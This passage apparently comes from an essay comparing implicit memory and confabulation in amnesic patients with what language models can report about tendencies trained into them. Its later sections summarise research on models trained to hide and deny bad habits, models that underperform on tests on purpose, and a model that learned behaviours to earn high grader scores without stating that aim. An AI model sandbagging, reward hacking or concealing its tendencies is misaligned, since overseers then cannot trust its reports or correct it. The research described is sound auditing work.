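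| Share of reviews judged correctly | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| A few examples in the prompt | 71.6% | 56.0% |
| A few examples in fast weights | 80.8% | 87.4% |
| 5,000 examples in fast weights | 87.5% | 90.4% |

The comparison with prompting overstates FAAST's advantage, because GPT2-XL uses prompt examples so poorly that they made its results worse. In a translation test with Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the two methods were closer when each had one example, though fast weights did better in three of the four language directions. Fast weights have a clearer advantage when there are thousands of examples, because they can absorb them without making the model slower to use. For German to English, 5,000 examples raised the score from 34.69 to 37.10 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

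The test used reviews that were not among the examples, just as the patients were tested on new words in mirror writing. The model had acquired a skill that applied to new cases without keeping a copy of the examples. FAAST goes through the examples only once, whereas G.P. needed 28 sessions to learn eight pairs of objects. One pass can be enough partly because the existing model already represents the relevant features of a review, so the matrix only has to connect them to labels. Bao and colleagues warn that the method may fail if those features are missing and may be less effective for tasks that combine several steps of reasoning.

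The main experiments measured how well the models did the tasks, but testers did not ask the models whether they had seen any examples. Asking would be easy with Qwen2.5, which can follow instructions. After 5,000 translation examples, testers could ask whether it had recently practiced anything. They could also show it pairs of sentences, one from the examples and one new, and ask which one it had seen. Judging by the arithmetic, it would probably do badly at picking the right one.

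### Where fast weights may differ from slow ones

It is tempting to apply the reversal curse directly to fast weights, because both involve facts stored in weights. The arithmetic of a single write gives some support for this. Suppose a model stores the value $(0, 1)$ under the key $(1, 0)$ with the additive rule. The matrix is then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query $(1, 0)$ correctly returns $(0, 1)$, but the query $(0, 1)$ returns $(0, 0)$, which means it retrieves nothing. The matrix still contains everything needed to answer in the other direction, since swapping its rows and columns would make $(0, 1)$ return $(1, 0)$. An engineer could do that in one line of code, but the model has no such operation.

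A whole model may still get around this. By the time a fast-weight layer processes the words "the director of", earlier layers may have combined them with the name that came before. The fast-weight layer could then store something about Daphne Barrington under a key for the film, as well as something about the film under a key for her. Whether it does depends on what its slow weights learned to write during training.

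Results from fine-tuned slow weights may not hold for delta-rule layers like those in Qwen3.5, because ordinary training shapes how a delta-rule layer writes but doesn't prepare slow weights to take in a new fact quickly. A model with delta-rule layers also gets the facts in its prompt, so by Lampinen and colleagues' definition it is learning in context, which was the more flexible condition. But that result doesn't transfer safely either, because an ordinary attention cache lets a model go back to each token's entry after it gets the question, and a fast-weight layer doesn't.

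TTT-E2E is closer to fine-tuning because it takes gradient steps on next-token prediction as it processes text. It therefore seems more prone to the reversal curse, although meta-learning has prepared its starting weights for those steps and could have made them more flexible.

Testers could find out by adapting the procedure proposed for the oboe. They would give a model like Qwen3.5 a text about a made-up director and film, then clear the attention cache and keep the fast weights. Next they would ask who directed the film or which film the person directed, varying the wording as Squire's laboratory did with E.P. Asking the same questions with the cache intact would show whether the model can reverse the fact at all. Zhao and Jones's memory layer would be interesting to test because it stores each token under the words before it. After processing "8320 is 964876", the layer may store little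 that helps the model find the label for 964876.

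## Acquired preferences and the reasons people give for them

Amnesic patients can acquire preferences for people and things, as well as skills. People seldom have to explain how they perform a skill such as tracing a star in a mirror, but friends and employers often ask them why they prefer one thing to another. They usually have an answer, and they may sincerely believe it even when it is wrong.

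### Claparède's pin

The best-known case is a 47-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, whom the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described in 1911 (English translation in Rapaport, 1951, *Organization and pathology of thought*). To test whether she would retain a painful event better than a neutral one, Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked her as he took her hand. A few minutes later she had forgotten the pain. When he reached for her hand again, she pulled it back without knowing why.

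When Claparède asked why she had withdrawn her hand, she first asked whether a person didn't have the right to do so. When he pressed her, she said, "Is there perhaps a pin hidden in your hand?" He asked why she suspected that, and she said that the idea had gone through her mind, or that people sometimes hide pins in their hands, but she never recognized the idea as a memory.

Later retellings simplify this. In *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*, Claparède's patient refuses his hand the next day and cannot recall the reason. In *Unconscious knowledge*, she refuses and claims it is well known that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. In the original case, she had no explanation at first and arrived at this general claim as Claparède questioned her.

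Her guess about the pin makes the case a less pure example of implicit memory than its reputation suggests. Someone who only noticed her own hand pulling back might suspect a wet palm or a crushing grip. She suspected a pin, so something of the event itself had probably come to mind, though she did not know where the idea came from. The case is also a single anecdote, with no record of how she responded to people who had never pricked her.

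### Liking without remembering

Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, played unfamiliar melodies to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, to alcoholics without it and to people who were not alcoholic. Five minutes later, everyone heard old and new melodies and said which they preferred. Having heard a melody before increased the patients' liking for it as much as it increased the other groups' liking, although the patients were much worse at recognizing which melodies they had heard.

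In the second experiment, the same people saw photographs of two men and heard an invented life story about each. One man did noble things in his story, such as saving someone's life, and the other did things like abusing his wife. About 20 days later, the patients recalled almost nothing of the stories, but 78% preferred the good man. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* (Olson, Heberlein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the figure ranged from 78% to 89% over three sessions, the earliest of which was two hours after the stories.

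These percentages are weaker evidence if the group was small. Seven out of nine is 78% and eight out of nine is 89%. If there were nine patients, at least seven would pick the good man by guessing about 9% of the time. But the patients also rated the bad man less favorably, and the melody results suggest an acquired preference too. Their ratings of the two men were milder than those of the comparison groups, so forgetting the stories seems to have weakened the preference.

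The melody result may not extend to every kind of memory loss. Halpern and O'Connor (2000) ran a similar test in *Implicit Memory for Music in Alzheimer's Disease*. Healthy older adults recognized few of the melodies but still rated them as more pleasant than new ones. Patients with Alzheimer's disease neither recognized the melodies nor preferred them. Halpern and O'Connor suggest that the disease may have damaged the parts of the temporal lobes that process sound, which would have left little basis for a preference.

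People can also acquire preferences from how others treat them. Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio studied a patient called Boswell, who had lost the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides of his brain, along with other tissue. Over several days, one experimenter was always kind to him, one was neutral and one was curt. As Olson and colleagues recount, he later preferred the kind experimenter to the neutral one and the neutral one to the curt one, though he could not recall meeting any of them. Squire's classification links learned fear to the amygdala, but Boswell learned whom to avoid without a working amygdala, so acquired dislike must have at least one other basis.

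Olson and colleagues found a related effect in healthy people. They showed 23 students photographs of men, each with a sentence describing good luck, such as finding five dollars on the ground, or bad luck, such as spending three hours stuck in an elevator. The students liked the unlucky men slightly better, rating them 4.00 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.79 for the lucky men. When other students had to hold a visual pattern in mind during the task, this sympathy disappeared. After a delay long enough for people to forget who had been lucky, both younger and older adults preferred the lucky men.

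According to the researchers, good or bad events leave a good or bad feeling attached to a face, and people correct for it only while they remember what happened. Someone who remembers the elevator feels sorry for the man, while someone who has forgotten it has only a vague sense that something about him was unpleasant. Forgetting the reason for a preference can therefore reverse the preference as well as leave it unexplained.

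### Preferences that follow a forgotten choice

After choosing between two things they like about equally, people tend to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Psychologists have traditionally explained this change as a way to reduce the discomfort of giving something up. That explanation seems to require that people remember the choice.

In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues tested whether making a choice changes the preferences of amnesic patients. The patients ranked a set of art prints, chose between pairs of them, and later ranked them all again. They moved the chosen prints up and the rejected ones down as much as healthy people did, although they had little memory of having chosen. The researchers concluded that this change in preference can happen automatically.

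However, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this procedure can produce the same pattern when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a patient slightly prefers a harbor scene to a garden scene but happens to rank them the wrong way round the first time. When she has to choose between them, she takes the harbor, and she is likely to rank it higher the second time because she liked it better all along. Her choice revealed a preference that the first ranking had measured badly.

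In *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (2017), Mariam Chammat and colleagues corrected for this problem. Healthy people's preferences changed only for items they correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. Amnesic patients showed no change for choices they had forgotten. The 2001 result is therefore weak evidence that a forgotten choice can alter a preference. The good man and the melodies are better examples of a preference that persists after its cause is forgotten.

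### Can a preference form without awareness?

The patients in Johnson, Kim and Risse's study heard and presumably understood the life stories before forgetting them. Researchers disagree more about whether people can acquire a preference without ever noticing its cause.

Most of the research uses evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because it repeatedly appears with something pleasant or unpleasant. The most cited evidence that this can happen without awareness comes from the surveillance task, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio published in 2001. Participants play a security guard and watch a stream of words and pictures for particular targets. Among the items that seem irrelevant, one Pokémon character always appears with pleasant words and images and another with unpleasant ones. Afterwards people tend to prefer the first character, and Olson and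 Fazio found this even among those who did not report the pairings.

In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,478 adults in 12 laboratories, after registering their plan. The result depended on who counted as unaware. Olson and Fazio had asked two open questions, including whether people noticed anything out of the ordinary, and had excluded only those who correctly described both pairings. The people who remained under that rule showed a small effect, but there was no significant effect under any of three other rules.

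In *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data and added their own stricter rule. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Who counts as aware | Share excluded | Effect in everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Describes both pairings correctly (original rule) | 7.6% | 0.12 |
| Mentions any systematic pairing | 30.6% | 0.05, not significant |
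| Thinks the pairings occurred, when told that they did for some people | 47.9% | Not significant |
| Picks out both characters correctly, with some confidence | 26.9% | Not significant |
| Aware by any of the four rules above | 54% | 0.00 |

Someone who said that one Pokémon repeatedly appeared with nice pictures, but did not mention the other Pokémon, counted as unaware under the original rule. Kurdi and colleagues call such people partially aware. There were 333 of them, compared with 1,007 fully unaware people, who mentioned no pairing. If the effect was 0.12 in the two groups together and 0.05 in the fully unaware group, it must have been around 0.33 in the partially aware group, so most of the combined effect came from the partially aware.

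Olson and Fazio regarded the replication as an unqualified success, while some of their co-authors took the same data as evidence against unaware learning. One argument for Olson and Fazio's view was that the effect did not differ significantly between the rules for classifying participants as unaware. Kurdi and colleagues answer that this comparison is misleading because the groups overlap, since everyone counted as unaware under a strict rule is also counted as unaware under a lenient one.

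The strict rules can also exclude the people the experiment is looking for. Suppose a participant has come to like one character without knowing why. If a researcher asks her which one appeared with pleasant pictures, she may pick it because she likes it. She then counts as aware, although she inferred the pairing from her preference. This problem is smaller for the rule about mentioning any pairing, because the open questions do not offer her a choice of characters, and the effect was also not significant under that rule.

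None of the measures of awareness was very reliable. The share of people who mentioned any pairing ranged from 15% at one site to 74% at another, and nearly half of all participants counted as aware under a rule that few people met but unaware under one that many people met. Under the strictest rule, the data favored no effect by about 23 to 1 with standard statistical assumptions, but by only 1.6 to 1 with assumptions suited to a very small effect. If unaware conditioning occurs in this task, the effect is probably tiny.

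Kurdi and colleagues also point out that people who have forgotten a pairing by the end of an experiment may still have noticed it at the time. The experiments with amnesic patients show that a preference can survive without memory of its cause. This is much better established than the claim that a preference can form without awareness.

### What people say when asked why

When asked about a preference whose origin she cannot recall, a person can decline to give a reason and say that she just feels that way, as E.P. more or less did when he said his hand went for the right object. She can instead give a plausible but wrong reason, or infer the right one from evidence without remembering it.

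Writers often call the second response confabulation, a false account of one's past or one's reasons given without intent to deceive. The word originally described a symptom of brain damage. *Thiamine Deficiency Induced Neurochemical, Neuroanatomical, and Neuropsychological Alterations* lists it with profound amnesia as a key feature of Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome. Clinical confabulation usually concerns events. A patient who has been in a hospital bed all week may describe taking a business trip yesterday, sometimes unprompted, and may try to leave for a meeting. In ordinary confabulation, a healthy person gives a false reason for a real choice, usually because someone has asked.

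Amnesia alone does not seem to cause clinical confabulation. Moore and Turnbull (2022), in *Like a rolling stone*, report that it appears to be absent after damage to the hippocampus but is common when the damage lies further forward in the same circuit. They describe a young man, GA, who became amnesic after surgeons cut part of his fornix, a bundle of fibers leading from the hippocampus. In his first therapy session, he told a story several times about a rich classmate's birthday car, which was a Range Rover in the first telling, a Hummer in the second and a Ferrari in the third. Moore and Turnbull consider this a possible sign of mild confabulation.

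Claparède's patient and the patients studied by Johnson, Kim and Risse had Korsakoff's syndrome, so any false reason they gave could be a symptom of that disease and therefore weak evidence about memory loss in general. Better evidence that giving false reasons is normal comes from people with healthy brains.

### Nisbett and Wilson

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, they mentioned qualities such as the knit or the sheerness. None mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested that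 it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

In another study, students memorized pairs of words and then named products in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across several such cues, memorizing the relevant pair raised the chance of the expected answer from about 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they thought of Tide, they said it was the best-known brand, their mother used it, or they liked the box. The pairs had primed their answers, and they missed this influence despite their good explicit memory of the pairs. When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they might have.

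A third experiment tested where the reasons come from. Students read a job applicant's file and judged how likable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she was. The researchers varied five details in the file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. They measured each detail's actual effect by comparing the judgments of students who had read different versions. They also asked the students how much each detail had influenced them. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, read brief descriptions of the details and guessed how each would affect a judgment.

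The students' reports closely matched the observers' guesses. Both were accurate about intelligence and mostly wrong about the other three judgments. If the students had been observing their own thinking, they should have been more accurate than the observers, who could not observe it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups used the same common theories about what makes people likable or clever, and that the students were right when the theory was right.

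The conclusion is much stronger than the experiment alone can support. Agreement with observers does not prove that someone lacks access to her reasons. For example, a diner who sends back soup because it is cold will give the reason anyone watching would guess, but she may still know it directly. Cases in which participants and observers make the same mistake are more informative.

In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that it might be unfair to count even those answers as mistakes. Each student read only one file, so she never saw the same applicant both with and without the spilled coffee. The researchers could calculate the coffee's effect by comparing both groups' answers, but she had only her own judgment. The average effect may also differ from the effect on any one student. If the coffee made half the students like the applicant more and the other half like her equally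 less, the average effect would be zero, and every student who reported an influence would be right about herself but wrong by the researchers' measure.

In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon raised a different objection, that the questions came too late. People can often report what they are attending to while they solve a problem, because the information is still in mind. If a researcher waits until afterwards and asks for a general cause, people may have forgotten the relevant thoughts or never had any, and they fill the gap by inference. On this view, errors in late explanations do not discredit what people report as they think.

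Ben Newell and David Shanks offered another interpretation of the stocking study in 2014, arguing that position may have influenced shoppers only through their judgments of quality. A shopper might examine the pairs from left to right, find each at least as good as the last, and choose the rightmost pair because it felt softest. Her reason would then be true, though it would leave out why that pair felt softest. Under the information criterion that Shanks helped formulate, researchers should have asked about the comparisons she made, since she may have known nothing about the effect of position itself.

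These replies weaken the claim that people have no access to their reasons. They do not undermine the narrower finding that people can confidently give a reason that omits an influence on them, even when they remember the event that influenced them.

### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues removed some of this uncertainty in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

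The 120 participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including swaps they only later said they had suspected, the figure was no more than 26%. Most who missed a swap explained the choice without hesitation, and some cited features that only the face they had not chosen had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. The explanations for swapped photographs were about as detailed, emotional and certain as those for real choices.

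Hall and colleagues found in 2010 that people often miss swaps between foods, as they do with strangers' faces, which may be easy to confuse. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and were then asked to sample it again and explain their choice. The containers had hidden second compartments that let the researchers swap the samples, so some shoppers were given the jam or tea they had rejected. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the pairs were very different, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half.

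A man who says he chose a face for its earrings, when the face he chose had none, cannot be reporting the cause of his choice. This is clearer here than in the studies with stockings or job applicants, where researchers had to infer the cause from averages. But the result does not show that his explanations of real choices are equally unfounded. He may have had good access to his reasons when he pointed, and lost it when he was looking at a different face and did not suspect a trick.

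False explanations can also change later preferences. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between the same faces a second time. Participants became more likely to pick a face they had earlier been tricked into thinking they had chosen. Explaining why they liked the face apparently led them to like it. Unlike the amnesic patients, these participants had seen the face they thought they had chosen.

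| What people say about the cause | Where researchers have seen it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| They give no reason | Claparède's patient at first; E.P. | Individual cases |
| They give a plausible wrong reason | Stockings | Nearly all shoppers, if position was the cause |
| | Swapped faces | Most of the swaps, since people missed at least 74% |
| They reach the right cause without remembering or noticing it | Claparède's patient and the pin | One case, perhaps helped by a fragment of memory |
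| | Word pairs and detergents | About a third, after a direct question |

The high rates for wrong reasons come from experiments that hid the true cause, so we can't infer from them how often people are wrong in daily life. The other two responses may be more common than they appear in the table, because few experiments have counted them. It is also awkward to reply that there was no reason when an experimenter asks "why did you choose this one?"

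### Asking a model with fast weights about a preference

Fast weights could hold a preference without its reason, much as Olson and colleagues describe. Suppose a model reads that a flood destroyed a supplier's warehouse, and its fast weights retain little more than an association between the supplier's name and "bad". Much later, the model ranks that supplier last. If the report had still been in its attention cache, the model might have treated the flood as bad luck and ranked the supplier higher.

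If a tester asks for the reason and the model answers "unreliable delivery", the answer alone would not show where it came from. The tester could add a control modeled on Nisbett and Wilson's observers. The tester would clear the attention cache, as in the oboe experiment, and give the same ranking to a second copy of the model whose fast weights have been reset. The second copy would explain why someone might have ranked the supplier last. If both copies give the same reasons equally often, the first is probably inferring its reasons from the ranking and general knowledge.

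If the first copy mentions a flood far more often than the second, it has retained some content from what it read, as Claparède's patient had when she suspected a pin. The tester could then ask the first copy whether it had read about the flood or was only guessing, and whether the flood had affected its ranking. To check the last answer, the tester would need to compare that ranking with one from another copy that read the same text without the flood. Smith and Miller's students could not make that comparison, because each read only one file. A tester can make it for a single model by running the model from the same starting point with and without the flood in the text.

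## What language models can report about tendencies trained into their weights

Researchers can already fine-tune a model to have a tendency, then ask about it in a new conversation, where none of the training examples are in the model's input or attention cache. The tendency remains, much as patients with Korsakoff's syndrome still preferred the man described as good after forgetting his life story. Because the researchers chose the examples, they know what a correct report would be.

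Most of these experiments use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original weights alone.

### Risky choices, insecure code and a secret word

Jan Betley and colleagues started much of this work with *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on choices between a safe option and a risky one, such as a sure payment and a gamble. Each model's training answers were either all risky or all safe, but nothing labeled them that way. In a new conversation, models that had learned to gamble described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that the models could not have copied this description from a training text. They also could not have inferred it from their earlier choices, because the new conversation contained none of them.

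Other models learned to write code with security flaws. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that one of them could state that its code was insecure. Others learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word without saying it first.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran these tasks on open models to see how little training was enough. They compared a full adapter in every layer with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, in a single layer. They also tried a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state at one layer.

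| Share of answers that showed self-awareness | Full adapter | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Some questions offered only two answers, such as risk or safety, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The secret word was a harder test. The model had to pick the word out of a list of ten, define it, or name a film with it in the title.

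These reports describe the content of a tendency. At least one question told the model that it had been fine-tuned and asked only which way the training had shifted its behavior, so the model could answer correctly without access to the tendency's source.

### Reporting how much each attribute counts

Plunkett and colleagues asked models for a more precise report than "I like risk". They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. These attribute weights never appeared in the training data.

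Afterwards the researchers used a new set of choices to estimate how heavily each model weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report those weights. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and reported weights, which would be 1 for perfect reports and about 0 for guesses.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
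| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practicing accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model knew only what most people want in a condo, because it could not have guessed random weights from that knowledge. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own decision weights is about 0.80.

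Practice in reporting also helped with preferences the researchers had not trained, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because an untrained preference about cereal probably follows common sense, and another model might have reported it equally well.

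It is also unclear whether these preferences belong to the model or to the character it plays. The model reports how it weighs ceiling height in the role of Macbeth, which may be closer to knowledge of a character than to self-knowledge.

### One direction behind both the choice and the words

The rank-1 result suggests how a model could describe a tendency without any memory of acquiring it. In a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, a rank-1 adapter changes the output to

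$$h = Wx + \alpha\, b\,(a^\top x)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors learned in training and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The added term has the same form as a single write under the additive rule for fast weights, with $a$ as the key and $b$ as the value. If $a^\top x$ comes out at about the same number for every input, the adapter adds nearly the same vector every time and works as a steering vector.

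Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that larger adapters also often push a model along a single direction, even though their rank-64 adapters could have pushed it in many. The researchers recorded the vector a one-layer adapter added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors lay almost along a single line. In a model trained to avoid risk, the words closest to that line included "lowering" and "cautious", along with an unexplained "clarinet".

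Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents general ideas such as caution, and that many of its computations use them. Training pushes the model in the direction that represents caution. This makes the model more likely to choose the sure payment, and also more likely to answer "safe" when asked what it prefers.

There does not seem to be a single direction for self-awareness in general. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the directions for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated. When they used one task's direction with the other task's questions, only 10% to 22% of answers showed self-awareness. The effect therefore depends on which direction is used, and an arbitrary disturbance does not make the model report its tendency.

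### Self-knowledge or a common cause

A man who has slept badly may turn down an invitation and then, when a friend asks what he is like, describe himself as unsociable. He is right, but lack of sleep may have caused both the refusal and the description without his noticing anything about himself. If he also thinks his friends have become unsociable, his description was hardly specific to him.

A steering vector could work in the same way. A simple check would be to ask the gambling model what a stranger or another AI would choose. If it predicts that they would gamble too, its answer about itself is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The example questions that Bozoukov and colleagues publish are all about the model itself.

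A common cause behind a tendency and the model's report of it can be enough if the aim is only a correct report, but it should fail when the tendency depends on circumstances. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in its instructions. The model did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley's group had more success with this task, so the failure may not be general.

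The characters' preferences in Plunkett and colleagues' study are hard to explain by a single bias applied to every choice, because that would give Macbeth and Thor the same preferences. The model must store something that depends on the character's name. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may have also taught the model to report these preferences accurately, without the model inspecting anything.

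In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. They trained the open model Qwen3-32B on the same kind of choices and tested it at intervals.

| | Choices match the trained weights | Reports match the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model resembled the amnesic patient E.P., who chose the right object but could not say how. Unlike E.P., it became able to report with only further practice at choosing. Smaller models in the same family learned the choices about as well but never reported them accurately, and two of them gave reports somewhat opposite to their choices.

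The change seems to involve where in the network the preference is stored. When Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter layer by layer, they found that the model that reported accurately depended on layers five or six earlier than the model that reported inaccurately. They then retrained a 40-layer model that had never learned to report well, adapting only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and its reports became markedly better. They suspect that the layers that put a preference into words can use it only if it is available early enough.

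The researchers also compared how the same adapter weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, 32 accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and 32 inaccurate ones averaged 0.08. The groups overlap, so a model's score can't establish whether it reports accurately. The researchers suggest that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unrelated to its choices. Nisbett and Wilson thought people did the same whenever a common theory about behavior happened to be true.

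Whether a report produced by the same weights as the behavior counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Atkinson and colleagues count a shared cause as evidence that a report is grounded in the behavior. Siyuan Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that introspection also requires privileged access, meaning that the model knows something about itself that an outsider could not learn as easily. By that standard, the model's reports about itself should be compared with an outsider's reports about it.

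### Strangers to themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made that comparison for tendencies that nobody had deliberately implanted. They tested nine base models from six laboratories. Three of the models were tested both with and without reasoning, for 12 entries in total. Nine evaluations covered behavior such as discrimination, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. In one of them, they measured how often in each academic subject a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict those rates.

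| Who makes the prediction, and from what | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own measured behavior in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, from the same questions, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
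| Other models, from the same questions, about themselves | 0.35 |

The question about AI agents in general serves the same purpose as Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who guessed what would sway a judgment without making that judgment themselves. If a model had private knowledge of its own tendencies, asking about "you" should have produced more accurate predictions than asking about agents in general. It did not, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Each model's predictions also matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27).

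Naming the model changed the answers only for harmful behavior, where models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably more accurate about themselves.

The correlation of 0.04 probably understates what the models could report. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject, so its predictions could not reflect differences between subjects. When the researchers asked models to compare two situations instead of naming a rate, the correlation rose to 0.22. Direct self-report therefore does badly on the sensitivity criterion that psychologists apply to tests of awareness, because a model may deny a tendency it could rank correctly. The higher correlation still doesn't show that models have private knowledge, because the general question avoids most of the denial and predicts at least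 as well.

Language models may have a little knowledge of their own tendencies. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behavior could predict, answers based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what the model did. But that correlation could come from reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge.

### Why trained preferences are easier to report

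These results are compatible with the fine-tuning results. Because Plunkett's weights were random, general knowledge was no help, yet the fine-tuned models still did better than the original ones. They therefore passed a version of the observer test that ordinary self-descriptions failed. Several differences could explain the contrast.

One explanation is that models sometimes differ too little to have much to report about themselves. They mostly find the same academic subjects hard, so a model has almost nothing distinctive to report there. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models differed a great deal on two tests of whether AI agents break the policies they work under, and their direct self-reports were still almost uninformative (0.01 and 0.08).

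The strength of the training probably matters more. Fine-tuning adjusts a few quantities thousands of times, while an ordinary tendency is a by-product of everything the model learned. The studies also asked different kinds of questions. Plunkett's models reported on the kind of decision they had practiced, with the options shown to them. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate across many situations, and they suggest that no single run of the network represents such a rate.

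An intermediate case supports the point about strength. Fine-tuning can make a model more or less willing to help with harmful requests even when its developer only wanted, say, a better customer-service assistant. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) took 213 fine-tuned models published by others and measured how each had changed in 13 categories of harm. They then asked the models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither. The models were right 13% to 32% of the time, below the 33% expected from random guessing. These scores are consistent with models giving nearly the same answer every time. So a model can be unable to report a change caused by fine-tuning, at least when the change is a side effect.

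Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict what was in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before it. A model with fast weights could have a milder version of this problem, because it also writes the tester's question to its weights before it answers.

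### Training models to confess

If models don't report their tendencies unaided, training may help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of a model to each have a known quirk, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that made any of these copies describe its quirk when attached to it. They hoped the adapter would also work on models with quirks that were not in its training data.

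The adapter worked to a degree on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden bad habits, all trained to deny them. An AI investigator that could question the models through the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be right.

The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to make models confess to the habits it was trained on even when they don't have them. For example, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests admitted to something of the kind in 33% of their answers, but other models did so in 15.8% of theirs. If one model in ten underperformed on purpose, only about 19% of such admissions would be true.

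The adapter also led a model to report some of its habits without the reason for them. The model had learned 52 behaviors that all served to earn high scores from an automatic grader. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated that it was trying to earn high scores from the grader.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly releases information already in the model. A rank-1 version in a single layer, which seems too small a change to teach a new skill, achieved about 69% of the full adapter's performance. They do not claim that the result is introspection.

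Yoshida and colleagues built an adapter for side effects that receives the fine-tuned model's changes as a separate input. They compared it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, and measured how often each correctly identified whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

| What was new in the test | Model | Asked directly | Always the most common answer | Probe | New adapter |
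|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned models | Qwen3-14B | 13% | 65% | 66% | 73% |
| | Gemma3-12B | 29% | 54% | 51% | 61% |
| The categories of harm | Qwen3-14B | 27% | 44% | 65% | 67% |
| | Gemma3-12B | 23% | 45% | 65% | 61% |
| Both | Qwen3-14B | 22% | 48% | 45% | 56% |
| | Gemma3-12B | 32% | 51% | 47% | 52% |

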